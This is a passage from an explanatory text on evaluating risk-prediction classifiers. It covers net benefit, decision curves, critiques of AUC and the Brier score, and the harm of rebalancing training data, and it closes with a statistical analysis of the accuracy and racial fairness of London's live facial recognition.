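Giving every woman advanced surgery would achieve most of the 0.443 without any model. Compared with that policy, ADNEX spares 296 women a needless advanced operation but misses 20 cancers. At nine needless operations to one missed cancer, sparing 296 women is worth about as much as finding 33 cancers, so the model's net gain is equivalent to finding about 13 more cancers among 894 women. This is also equivalent to avoiding 13 needless advanced operations per 100 women without missing any more cancers. The gain is useful, but a reader who saw only the AUC of 0.91 might expect a larger one.

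A decision curve plots net benefit against t over a range of thresholds. Two reference lines show the net benefit of flagging everyone and of flagging nobody. Flagging nobody always has a net benefit of zero. The net benefit of flagging everyone equals the prevalence when t is zero, because false positives then have no weight, and falls to zero when t equals the prevalence. A model is worth using at the thresholds where its curve lies above both lines. ADNEX's curve was above both at every threshold from 5 to 40 per cent, so all the clinicians would have reason to use it despite their disagreement.

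The relevant reference line depends on what people would do without a model. When an event is rare, flagging everyone usually makes little sense, so the model has to beat flagging nobody. With ADNEX, the clinicians' thresholds are all below the prevalence, so the model has to beat giving everyone advanced surgery.

The recalibrated row shows how badly accuracy can mislead. ADNEX's probabilities were too low in these data, where 23 per cent more women had cancer than it predicted. Correcting them moved more women above the 10 per cent threshold, which found 13 more cancers but added 105 false positives. If one missed cancer counts as much as nine false positives, this is a very slight improvement, and net benefit rises from 0.443 to 0.444. Accuracy falls by ten percentage points because it weights both errors equally, and the Matthews correlation coefficient falls from 0.63 to 0.48. Anyone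 choosing between the two versions on either measure would have kept the uncorrected probabilities.

Another way to deal with poor calibration is to leave the probabilities unchanged and search for the cut-off with the lowest weighted total of errors. When a missed cancer counted as much as nine false positives, the best cut-off was 6 per cent for the original ADNEX and 15 per cent for the recalibrated version. Both gave exactly the same weighted total, because recalibration does not change the ranking of patients. But this method requires local data with known outcomes, and a doctor who sees "6 per cent" on a screen will still read it as the patient's actual risk.

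### The worked example at different costs

In the example with 10,000 people, the model flags 140 positives and 980 negatives. If a false positive does one ninth as much harm as a true positive does good, these flags have a net benefit of 0.0140 − 0.0980/9, or +0.0031. If the ratio is one quarter, which corresponds to a threshold of 20 per cent, the net benefit is 0.0140 − 0.0980/4, or −0.0105, and the agency would do better to flag nobody. The flags break even at a ratio of 140/980, or one seventh. This corresponds to a threshold of 12.5 per cent, which is also the model's PPV. In general, acting on a fixed set of flags does more good than harm only when their PPV exceeds the threshold t.

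An agency that takes false positives more seriously can also raise the threshold. The table compares the 1,120 existing flags with those from flagging only people whose true risk is at least t, under the same normal assumption as before.

| False positives accepted per true positive | t | Net benefit of the 1,120 flags | Flags at or above t | Net benefit of those flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | +0.0031 | 97 true, 321 false | +0.0061 |
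| 7 | 12.5% | 0 | 86 true, 234 false | +0.0053 |
| 4 | 20% | −0.0105 | 63 true, 108 false | +0.0036 |

The model is useful in every row, provided that the threshold suits the relative harm of false positives and false negatives. Its existing threshold corresponds to a risk of only 3.9 per cent, which would suit someone willing to accept about 25 false positives per true positive, such as a doctor ordering a cheap blood test.

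### Hand's objection to AUC

Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, argued that AUC contains assumptions about cost that differ from one model to the next. He therefore considered it a mistake to turn to AUC when the cost ratio is unknown, as people often do because it covers every threshold.

Hand's argument starts from a hospital that is unsure of the cost ratio and wants to average a model's losses over many possible ratios, giving more weight to the more likely ones. For each ratio, it would use the threshold that minimises the loss. Hand proved that AUC, after rescaling, is an average of this kind, but its weights come from the model's scores. A cost ratio gets a lot of weight if many people have scores near its threshold, and none if nobody does.

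Two simple models show the problem. Both are calibrated, and both score 10,000 people with a prevalence of 2 per cent.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People given a risk of 1% | 5,000 | 9,000 |
| People given a higher risk | 5,000 at 3% | 1,000 at 11% |
| AUC | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Weight on accepting 99 false positives per true positive | 50% | 90% |
| Weight on accepting 32 | 50% | None |
| Weight on accepting 8 | None | 10% |

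Someone who would accept 15 false positives per true positive has a threshold of about 6 per cent. The second model is better for that person because it picks out 1,000 people whose risk is above the threshold, while the first picks out nobody. Neither model's AUC takes that ratio into account. Hand likens comparing models by AUC to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then comparing the numbers to decide who is taller. The harm assigned to missing a cancer should not depend on which model a hospital is testing.

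Hand's remedy, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every model. Ideally, researchers choose these weights from their knowledge of the problem. As a default, Hand proposed the Beta(2,2) distribution, which gives most weight to equal costs and less towards the extremes. The H-measure is one minus the ratio of the model's average loss to that of a useless model, so a useless model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1.

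Hand admitted that his default was arbitrary, and it suits medical cases poorly. Only about a third of its weight falls on the thresholds of 5 to 40 per cent that clinicians gave for ADNEX, and less than 3 per cent falls on thresholds below 10 per cent. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) proposes a new default for unbalanced outcomes. Its weight peaks where the threshold equals the prevalence, so in the worked example it would give the most weight to the view that missing a positive is 49 times as bad as a false positive. Like the sum of sensitivity and specificity, the new default bases how bad each error is on how rare the event is.

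Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that Hand's conclusion depends on assuming that users always choose the best threshold. They consider someone who picks a person at random from the data and uses that person's score as the threshold, whatever the costs. If every balance of costs is equally likely, and both outcomes count equally, then

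expected loss = (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4.

The weights no longer depend on the model, so AUC is a consistent measure of loss. But this assumes an odd decision-maker who picks the threshold at random. Even a perfect ranking then has an expected loss of 1/4, because a random threshold is often a bad one. Flach and colleagues also point out that the H-measure is close to an older measure, the area under the cost curve, and that the H-measure's default weights are no better justified than uniform ones.

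A later paper by the same team, *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018), describes a more realistic use for AUC. It shows that the right measure depends on how the user will set the threshold. In its comparison of two models on the same data, Model A has the better AUC (0.79 against 0.67), but Model B has the better Brier score (0.24 against 0.33). The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1, so lower is better.

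| How the user sets the threshold | Expected loss, Model A | Expected loss, Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At the probability that the costs imply | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| By deciding from the costs what share of people to flag | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model A ranks people well, but its Brier score is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving everyone a probability of 50 per cent. Users do badly if they rely on its probabilities, but if they use only its ranking, they do better than anyone using Model B.

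Hand's objection is therefore valid against using AUC to summarise costs for people who set thresholds by cost. It does not affect the pairwise meaning of AUC, as Flach and colleagues say. It also matters less to an agency that selects as many of the highest-scoring cases as its staff can handle, because it never compares a score with a cost.

### The Brier score as an average over costs

Flores, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, want researchers to judge models by the consequences of the decisions they lead to. They express many common measures in terms of the same loss. If c is the cost of a false positive as a share of the two costs combined, then

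loss at c = c × FP/N + (1 − c) × FN/N.

For a calibrated model the best threshold is c itself, so c plays the same role as t in net benefit.

Accuracy is one minus twice the loss at c = 1/2, where both errors are equally bad. Flores and colleagues point out that using accuracy in criminal sentencing would treat wrongful imprisonment as no worse than wrongful release, contrary to most legal and ethical traditions. Likewise, ADNEX's accuracy measures its value to a doctor who thinks needless advanced surgery is as bad as undertreated cancer.

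The Brier score is proportional to the average loss over all values of c from 0 to 1, with equal weight on each. One person's prediction shows why. Suppose a model gives a negative a risk of 30 per cent. Users with thresholds below 30 per cent wrongly flag this person, each with a loss of c. Adding up those losses from 0 to 0.3 gives 0.045, and twice that is 0.09, which is the squared error, 0.3². If the same person had been a positive, users with thresholds above 30 per cent would have missed them, each with a loss of 1 − c. Adding up those losses from 0.3 to 1 gives 0.245, and twice that is 0.49, or 0.7².

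This gives the Brier score a practical meaning that its usual definition lacks. The score covers calibration as well as ranking, because wrong probabilities lead to wrong decisions. But giving every c equal weight takes in many cost ratios that no doctor would consider. The statisticians Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers made this criticism in 2017, using simulated tests for a condition with a prevalence of 20 per cent. Flores and colleagues reproduced their results, some of which follow.

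| | AUC | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score for 5–20% only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive test | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Well-calibrated model | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Highly specific test | 0.73 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Flag everyone | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Flag nobody | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

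By the ordinary Brier score, the highly sensitive test is twice as bad as flagging nobody, but for a doctor whose threshold is between 5 and 20 per cent, it is at least as good as anything else in the table. It scores badly because the Brier score also covers thresholds of 60 or 80 per cent, which no one intends to use and at which the test's many false positives would be very harmful.

The last column averages the loss only over plausible costs, as Flores and colleagues propose. With limits of 5 and 20 per cent, any prediction below 5 per cent is raised to 5 per cent and any above 20 per cent is lowered to 20 per cent. The evaluator calculates the average squared error of these altered predictions, subtracts the error that perfect predictions would have after the same alteration, and divides by the width of the range. A model gets no credit for telling a 1 per cent risk from a 4 per cent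 risk, because both lead to the same decision. The ranking in the last column closely follows net benefit at 5 per cent, except that flagging everyone ranks lower because it is worthless at 20 per cent.

The restricted score can reverse the choice of model, favouring one that is worse overall but better for the decision it has to support. American guidelines differ on how high a woman's risk of breast cancer should be before she takes the preventive drug tamoxifen, with suggested thresholds between 1.66 and 3 per cent. Flores and colleagues compared four models, including one they had modified to focus on a threshold of 2 per cent. The modified model had a worse Brier score than the others, 0.0415 against 0.0263, and a slightly lower AUC than the best of them. Within the range of 1.66 to 3 per cent, however, its average loss was about 18 per cent lower than that of the other three. Flores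 and colleagues give no margin of error for that difference, and all four models ranked women poorly, with AUCs of about 0.6.

An average of net benefit over the same thresholds would be harder to interpret. Net benefit fixes the value of a true positive at 1 but changes the weight of a false positive with the threshold t, so, as Millard and Flach explain, differences in net benefit are not comparable between thresholds. At any single threshold, net benefit and the loss averaged in the Brier score favour the same model. An evaluator with one threshold can use either net benefit or that loss, but the restricted Brier score is better for a range of thresholds.

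Few researchers use these measures. Flores and colleagues had a language model read 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and note how each one evaluated models with two possible outcomes. Accuracy appeared in 56 per cent of such papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning and in 61 per cent at a conference on fairness and accountability. At a conference on health, 79 per cent reported AUC and 34 per cent reported accuracy. Measures such as the Brier score appeared in fewer than 15 per cent. The researchers checked only a few papers by hand, so the figures are approximate, but a few misreadings could not explain such large gaps. The high figure for accuracy at the fairness conference is the most surprising, because that conference deals with decisions where the two errors harm people very differently.

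### How rebalancing the training data does harm

If class imbalance and the cost of errors are separate problems, balancing the training data is the wrong way to account for that cost. Ruben van den Goorbergh, Maarten van Smeden and colleagues tested this in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), using simulations and a case study on ovarian cancer. They trained logistic regressions on data balanced by the methods described earlier. The resulting models greatly overestimated the risk and had no better AUC than models trained on the original data. Balancing raised sensitivity at the usual threshold of 0.5, but lowering the threshold on the original model had much the same effect. Andersen and colleagues later confirmed that balancing mainly harms calibration.

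Net benefit measures how this affects decisions. Balancing the training data in the worked example would multiply everyone's predicted odds by about 49, so a person with a true risk of 2 per cent would get a prediction of 50 per cent. A doctor who accepts nine false positives per true positive would use a threshold of 10 per cent, but with these inflated predictions that threshold would correspond to a true risk of about 0.2 per cent.

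| Training data | AUC | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 97 | 321 | +0.006 |
| Balanced | 0.90 | 197 | about 6,100 | −0.048 |

Although the ranking is the same in both rows and the doctor has weighed the two errors correctly, the balanced model still flags nearly two-thirds of patients and does far more harm than using no model. A developer could correct this by dividing the predicted odds by 49 or raising the threshold to 84 per cent. Either step only undoes the balancing, so it is simpler to train on the original data and set the threshold according to the harm of each error.

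### The measures that Van Calster and colleagues recommend

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 measures against two requirements. A measure should be proper, so that wrong probabilities cannot be expected to beat the true ones. It should also either describe statistical performance alone or take full account of the costs of errors, without mixing the two. Seventeen measures met both requirements. Fourteen met one, and only the F1 score, an average of PPV and sensitivity, met neither. They advise reporting four things:

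- the AUC, for how well the model ranks people
- a calibration plot, which compares predicted probabilities with how often the event occurred
- net benefit with a decision curve, or a similar measure of usefulness
- a plot of the predicted probabilities, drawn separately for positives and negatives

*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the version they published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, calls all four essential.

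ADNEX's AUC of 0.91 shows that it ranks tumours well. The calibration plot shows that its predicted risks were too low across almost the whole scale, which the AUC could not show. The decision curve shows that the model was still worth using. In the last plot, most benign tumours have a very low predicted risk, while malignant ones are spread from moderate to high, so a low prediction is more informative than a moderate one.

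They also recommend drawing the decision curve only over reasonable thresholds, since a model's advantage at a threshold of 80 per cent is irrelevant to a surgeon who would never wait for that much certainty. They plot calibration separately for women before and after the menopause, which can reveal problems that the overall plot hides. A validation study needs enough events for these results to be reliable. Early guidance suggested at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group, so the 106 suicides in the Oxford test of OxSATS were barely enough.

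Their view of PPV is more debatable. They class it as optional, to be reported only with the negative predictive value, because it is improper on its own. This is sound advice for choosing between models. But net benefit combines true and false positives into one number, so very different sets of flags can have the same net benefit. If one true positive offsets nine false positives, 140 true positives with 980 false positives have about the same net benefit as 31 true positives with no false positives. Someone deciding whether a programme treats people acceptably needs to know which of these sets it produces.

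### Who decides what a false positive costs

With ADNEX, the people who might be harmed are also the people who might benefit. A woman with an ovarian tumour doesn't know whether it is malignant, so she has reason to care about both errors. She can discuss the threshold with her surgeon and choose one for herself. Van Calster and colleagues expect the right weights to vary with patients' preferences. Flores and colleagues give the example of prostate cancer, where men may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad it would be to live with treatment's side effects.

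In pre-trial detention and fraud investigations, by contrast, the harm of a false positive falls on the person flagged, while most of the benefit of a true positive goes to possible victims or taxpayers. The ratio H/B then compares one person's loss with another person's gain, and the two have reason to value it differently. The officials who set the threshold are not neutral either, because the public will hear about a violent crime committed by someone they released, but nobody can identify a detained defendant who would have committed no crime.

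The possible answers differ widely. At the PPV of 12 per cent that Pollanen calculated for violent crime, detaining everyone flagged does more good than harm only if preventing one violent offence outweighs about seven needless detentions. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Applied to detention, that ratio would set the threshold at a 91 per cent probability of offending. Data on defendants cannot settle which view is right.

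One could ask what ratio people would accept before they knew whether they would be a victim, a true positive or a false positive. This is a reasonable test when everyone has a similar risk of being falsely flagged. But in Broward County, the false positive rate was about twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, so a ratio that seems fair for the county as a whole may be unfair to some residents. Net benefit does not reflect this difference, because it counts false positives without regard to who they are.

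Any threshold implies a ratio of harm to benefit, even if an agency leaves both out of its evaluation. If Smart Check's scores are read as probabilities, its threshold of 0.56 implies that a needless investigation is 1.3 times as bad as a justified one is good. If a score of 0.56 actually meant a risk of 9 per cent, as it might have among ordinary applicants, the city was acting as if the harm were only a tenth of the benefit. Poor calibration alone could therefore have changed the ratio thirteenfold without anyone deciding to do so.

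Flores and colleagues would ask experts in the field for a plausible range of costs, which is much better than deriving the range from a model's scores. Medical experts can speak for patients to some extent, but the obvious experts in welfare work for the agency that wants the investigations, so the range should also include figures from people who might be flagged. Amsterdam already had such a group in its Participation Council. If a model beats flagging nobody across the whole range, as ADNEX beat its alternatives at every threshold the clinicians named, the disagreement about costs does not affect the decision. If it does so only at the agency's own figures, the case for using it depends on whether the agency is entitled to impose them.

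## London's live facial recognition and the choice of denominator

The Metropolitan Police, London's main police force, uses live facial recognition to look for wanted people in crowds. Unlike the suicide and sepsis models, this system is nearly always right when it flags someone. The police and their critics still disagree about how accurate and fair it is, partly because they divide the same ten errors by different totals.

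Cameras film people in a public place, and software turns each face into a set of numbers, which it compares with those for the faces on a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The average size of a watchlist is 15,537, according to the High Court judgment in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). If two faces are similar enough to pass the threshold, the software sends an alert, and officers compare the images before deciding whether to stop the person. The system therefore makes a yes-or-no prediction about every passer-by. The positives are the passers-by who are on the watchlist, and they make up a very small share of the crowd.

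### Ten false alerts among three million faces

The force's annual report covers September 2024 to September 2025. In that time the cameras scanned 3,147,436 faces and sent 2,077 alerts, ten of them false.

| | On the watchlist | Not on the watchlist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2,067 | 10 | 2,077 |
| No alert | Unknown | Unknown | 3,145,359 |
| Total | Unknown | Unknown | 3,147,436 |

The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) gives a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent, which is the ten false alerts divided by all the faces scanned. Dividing by the number of alerts instead gives 0.48 per cent, about 1,500 times as high. The first figure is a passer-by's risk of a false alert, about one in 315,000 each time they walk past. An officer looking at an alert needs the second figure, since about one alert in 208 is wrong, which makes the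 PPV 99.5 per cent.

The false positive rate excludes people on the watchlist, but they are so few that it is also 0.0003 per cent. A rate this low is less impressive than it looks, because the system rarely sends alerts. If all 2,077 alerts had been wrong, the false alert rate would still have been only 0.07 per cent of faces.

A trial by London's rail police shows that a low false-match rate per face is little evidence of usefulness. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that the force spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The system produced one false match, or less than 0.0002 per cent of faces, but led directly to no arrests.

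The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests in the year of its report, equal to 46 per cent of the alerts. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objects that most of the people flagged "were not wanted for arrest". Watchlists also include people whom the police want to check on, so an alert can be correct even if the person is not wanted for arrest. In July 2025, for example, an alert led officers to a registered sex offender, and they found that he had broken a court order not to hide his internet history. But a correct alert can still lead to a needless stop for someone who has kept to their conditions. An alert can also count as a true positive when the person should not have been on the watchlist. *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (London Assembly, 2026) includes the London politician's claim that police have wrongly put children on watchlists.

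### Why most early alerts were wrong

South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports that 87.5 per cent of alerts were false in 2020, when the force began using the system operationally. This matches the share of wrong flags in the worked example. By 2025, the force's share had fallen to 0.56 per cent.

Earlier British tests also had a low false positive rate, but it was not low enough for scanning millions of faces. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, cites results from four deployments of older versions of the software. The software recognised about 72 per cent of the people it should have and sent a false alert for about one face in 1,000. Among 3.1 million faces, that rate would produce about 3,100 false alerts, more than all the alerts London had in a year. If 2,600 people on the watchlist had walked past, the old software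 would have found fewer than 1,900 of them, and over 60 per cent of its alerts would have been wrong.

The two error rates can also improve at different speeds. Holgate and Farbey record that between January and early September 2024 there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1 per cent of alerts were false. That July, the police raised the threshold from 0.60 to 0.64. Over the year covered by the annual report, false alerts per face were about a ninth of the rate in that earlier period, but the share of alerts that were false fell only to about a quarter of its earlier level. The share fell less because alerts of all kinds also became rarer, from about one per 700 faces to one per 1,500.

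### People on the watchlist whom the cameras miss

When the system fails to recognise someone on the watchlist, nobody notices, and the software immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone it does not match. The police therefore cannot count false negatives on the street, and none of their published error rates includes them. To estimate sensitivity, researchers have to send people whose identities they already know past the cameras.

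Mansfield did this for the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, with 405 volunteers at five deployments in London and Cardiff in 2022. Most were film extras, and some were police cadets. They walked past the cameras about 4,000 times, and staff logged each walk by scanning a barcode on the volunteer's badge. The laboratory later replayed the video against a watchlist of about 178,000 police photographs plus the volunteers' own.

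The report's headline figure is that the software recognised volunteers on 89 per cent of their walks at a threshold of 0.60. The Metropolitan Police has used a threshold of 0.64 since July 2024, and sensitivity at that threshold was 79 per cent in the test. Different face-detection settings explain part of the drop; with the same settings, sensitivity fell from 85 to 79 per cent. Missing more people may be reasonable if it reduces false alerts, which can lead to police stops.

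The next table shows how many people the cameras would have missed in the year of the annual report at different sensitivities.

| Assumed sensitivity | Passes by people on the watchlist | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 2,322 | 255 |
| 79% | 2,616 | 549 |
| 50% | 4,134 | 2,067 |

In every row, the PPV is 99.5 per cent and the false positive rate is 0.0003 per cent, so a system could miss half of its targets without either figure showing it.

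Sensitivity in real use is probably below 79 per cent, because the volunteers had recent, high-quality photographs on the watchlist, and staff had told them to walk through the cameras' range and not to look down at their phones. Someone avoiding the police might cover their face or take another street. On the busiest day, at the 0.60 threshold, the software recognised volunteers under 170 centimetres tall on 77 per cent of their walks and taller ones on 91 per cent, probably because the crowd blocked the view. However, the laboratory used compressed video, which may have made its results slightly worse than those of live cameras.

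Even at a sensitivity of 50 per cent, the likelihood ratio would be over 150,000, compared with 1.9 for the original Epic sepsis alarm. This is why facial recognition can have a high PPV even though only about one face in 1,200 belongs to someone on the watchlist. A low PPV is therefore not inevitable for rare outcomes. Recognising a face is easier than predicting suicide, however, because a person's identity is already fixed when the camera sees them, whereas suicide may depend on events that have not yet happened.

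### Eight of the ten were Black

The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* (2025) reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black, a proportion Big Brother Watch calls "disturbing". The police reply that the sample is very small and that any demographic imbalances "are not statistically significant".

With only ten false alerts, even the total is uncertain. If false alerts occur independently, the 95 per cent interval for the total is about 5 to 18, or 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of alerts. The interval for the share of false alerts that concern Black people is very wide, from 44 to 97 per cent, but it does exclude small shares.

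The 80 per cent is the share of wrongly flagged people who were Black. To find out whether a Black passer-by was more likely to be wrongly flagged, one also needs to know what share of the 3.1 million faces belonged to Black people. The table shows the result for three possible shares.

| Assumed share of faces that were Black | False alerts per million Black faces | False alerts per million other faces | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
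|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.7 | 0.8 | 16 | 3 to 155 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 1.1 | 6 | 1.2 to 58 |
| 60% | 4.2 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.5 to 26 |

Garbett found that over half of the deployments in 2024 were in areas with an above-average Black population. The highest share she lists is 40 per cent, in Thornton Heath. If 40 per cent of all the faces were Black and everyone had the same risk of a false alert, at least eight of ten false alerts would concern Black people only about 1 per cent of the time. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, unless the share of Black people in the crowds was much higher than in the areas Garbett lists.

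At the usual 5 per cent level, the police's claim about significance holds only if at least 44 per cent of the comparison group was Black. The claim could be true if, for instance, they compared the false alerts with all alerts, and half of all alerts concerned Black people. But that would test PPV, not whether Black passers-by were more likely to be wrongly flagged.

Calculating the false positive rate by group requires the number of faces scanned in each group. PPV requires the number of alerts in each group, and sensitivity requires planted volunteers from each. The number of faces is the hardest for the police to supply, because the software blurs and discards faces it does not match. They could estimate it by having staff classify the people in short samples of video. In 2022 the National Physical Laboratory used one-minute samples to estimate crowd size.

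A higher false positive rate for Black people could come from the makeup of the watchlist or from software that is worse at telling Black faces apart. As in the COMPAS dispute, unequal error rates alone would not identify the cause. A false alert requires a similar face on the watchlist, so other members of a group that is over-represented on the list have more people to be mistaken for. Jake Hurtfurt of Big Brother Watch told South West Londoner that the watchlist disproportionately targets ethnic minorities.

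### The laboratory test by ethnicity

Mansfield removed the effect of the watchlist by using about 60,000 photographs each of Asian, Black and White people. The table gives the number of volunteers who had at least one false match. The face-detection settings were the same throughout.

| Threshold | Asian, of 98 | Black, of 111 | White, of 170 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
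| 0.60 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a threshold of 0.56, the software falsely matched 20 per cent of the Black volunteers and 2 per cent of the White ones, a statistically significant imbalance. At 0.60 and above, Mansfield found no significant imbalance and judged the system equitable. But none of the six people falsely matched at 0.60 was White, although White volunteers made 45 per cent of the walks. If everyone had the same risk, that would happen about 3 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence because the comparison was chosen after the results were known, but the imbalance is in the same direction as at lower thresholds.

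The zeros at 0.64 also offer limited reassurance. With no errors in 4,000 attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about three in 4,000. Scaled from 178,000 photographs to London's average watchlist, that rate would produce roughly 200 false alerts among 3.1 million faces, compared with the ten London had. The test was therefore far too small to detect a difference between groups at London's current error rates.

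Big Brother Watch (2023) said the laboratory's report confirmed "significant race and sex biases" which police could reduce through their settings. The results support this for race at low thresholds, but not for sex, since the people falsely matched at 0.56 were 16 women and 17 men. The evidence on sensitivity is less clear. At 0.60 the software recognised Black women on 83 per cent of their walks and all other volunteers on 90 per cent. The p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so Mansfield classed the difference as not significant. A gap of seven percentage points would matter if it were real, and a p-value this close to the cut-off is not evidence that there is no gap.

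As the software improves, its fairness becomes harder to judge because there are fewer errors to study each year. Police forces could combine several years of data. If 80 of 100 false alerts involved Black people, the interval would narrow to between 71 and 87 per cent. More test walks would also help, but the National Physical Laboratory (2026) reused the 2022 dataset when it evaluated another company's system.

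### Shaun Thompson's case

On 23 February 2024, the cameras near London Bridge station matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to his brother, who was on the watchlist. Holgate and Farbey write that officers doubted the match but still questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He proved his identity with a picture of his passport on his phone. South West Londoner reports that the stop lasted 30 minutes. By contrast, the police say that of the ten people wrongly flagged in the year covered by the annual report, they did not stop four, spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each, and arrested none.

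An average rate of one in 315,000 describes Thompson's risk poorly. Someone who closely resembles a person on the watchlist may trigger an alert every time they walk past, while most people never will. The laboratory's test included identical twins whose still photographs had similarity scores of 0.7 to 0.8 with each other. A threshold of 0.64 would not prevent false alerts for one twin if the other were on the watchlist. Other volunteers were prone to false matches for no obvious reason, including one who scored above 0.60 against five different people in a search of still photographs.

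Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's use of the technology in court. The police revised their policy in September 2024 and later agreed to pay Thompson a settlement over the original claim. In April 2026, the High Court dismissed the challenge to the new policy, holding that the rules on why, where and for whom the police may use the cameras are clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions.

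The judges said little about accuracy or fairness in their ruling. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), the claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the public sector equality duty. They raised the risk of racial discrimination, but the judges found that they had not developed the argument. Nobody disputed the police's account of the laboratory's findings on race, and the judges noted that neither side had referred them to the report's text. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, concludes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. On the day of the judgment, Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported that an appeal would follow.

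Politicians have since cited the ruling alongside the error counts. The London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a motion that members passed by 14 votes to 3 in July, calls the technology "increasingly incredibly accurate" because it produced just 12 false alerts among more than three million faces in 2025. The motion does not mention how many people on the watchlist the cameras missed, or who was wrongly flagged.

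### How people understand these figures

Psychologists have tested whether people reason better with natural frequencies, which are counts that start from one group and divide it into smaller ones, such as "of 3,147,436 faces, 2,077 triggered an alert, and ten of those alerts were wrong". That wording includes both denominators, whereas readers given "0.0003 per cent" have to work out what it is a percentage of. "One in 315,000" is easier to picture, but readers still have to know whether it means faces or alerts.

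In a 1998 experiment, Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 48 doctors how likely it was that patients with positive test results had a disease. The doctors reasoned correctly in 10 per cent of cases when they got the information as percentages and in 46 per cent when they got natural frequencies. A 2017 meta-analysis by Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found lower success rates of about 4 per cent with percentages and 24 per cent with natural frequencies, so most people got the answer wrong even with natural frequencies.

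A confusion matrix contains the same counts, but Neth, Gradwohl and colleagues (2021) argue in *Perspectives on the 2 × 2 Matrix* that the way a problem is represented can both help and limit people's thinking. In *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020) used seven interviews and a survey of 102 people to show that non-experts struggled with terms such as "false positive" and with the standard table's layout, including which direction to read it in.

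They then tested alternative designs in an online experiment with 483 people, using predictions of reoffending. Replacing technical terms with descriptions of the situation, such as "did not reoffend" instead of "negative", improved understanding. Flow charts were the design that most helped people answer questions correctly. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) later combined Shen and colleagues' flow chart with their bar chart. It reports that, when people compared two matrices, it was very helpful to show the total numbers of positives, negatives and each kind of prediction, which are the denominators that a percentage alone leaves out.

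A flow chart of London's figures would begin with 3,147,436 faces and split them into 2,077 with an alert and 3,145,359 without. Those with an alert would divide into 2,067 people who were on the watchlist and ten who were not. Those without an alert would divide the same way, but both boxes would be marked "unknown", showing that the police have no count of the people on the watchlist the cameras missed.
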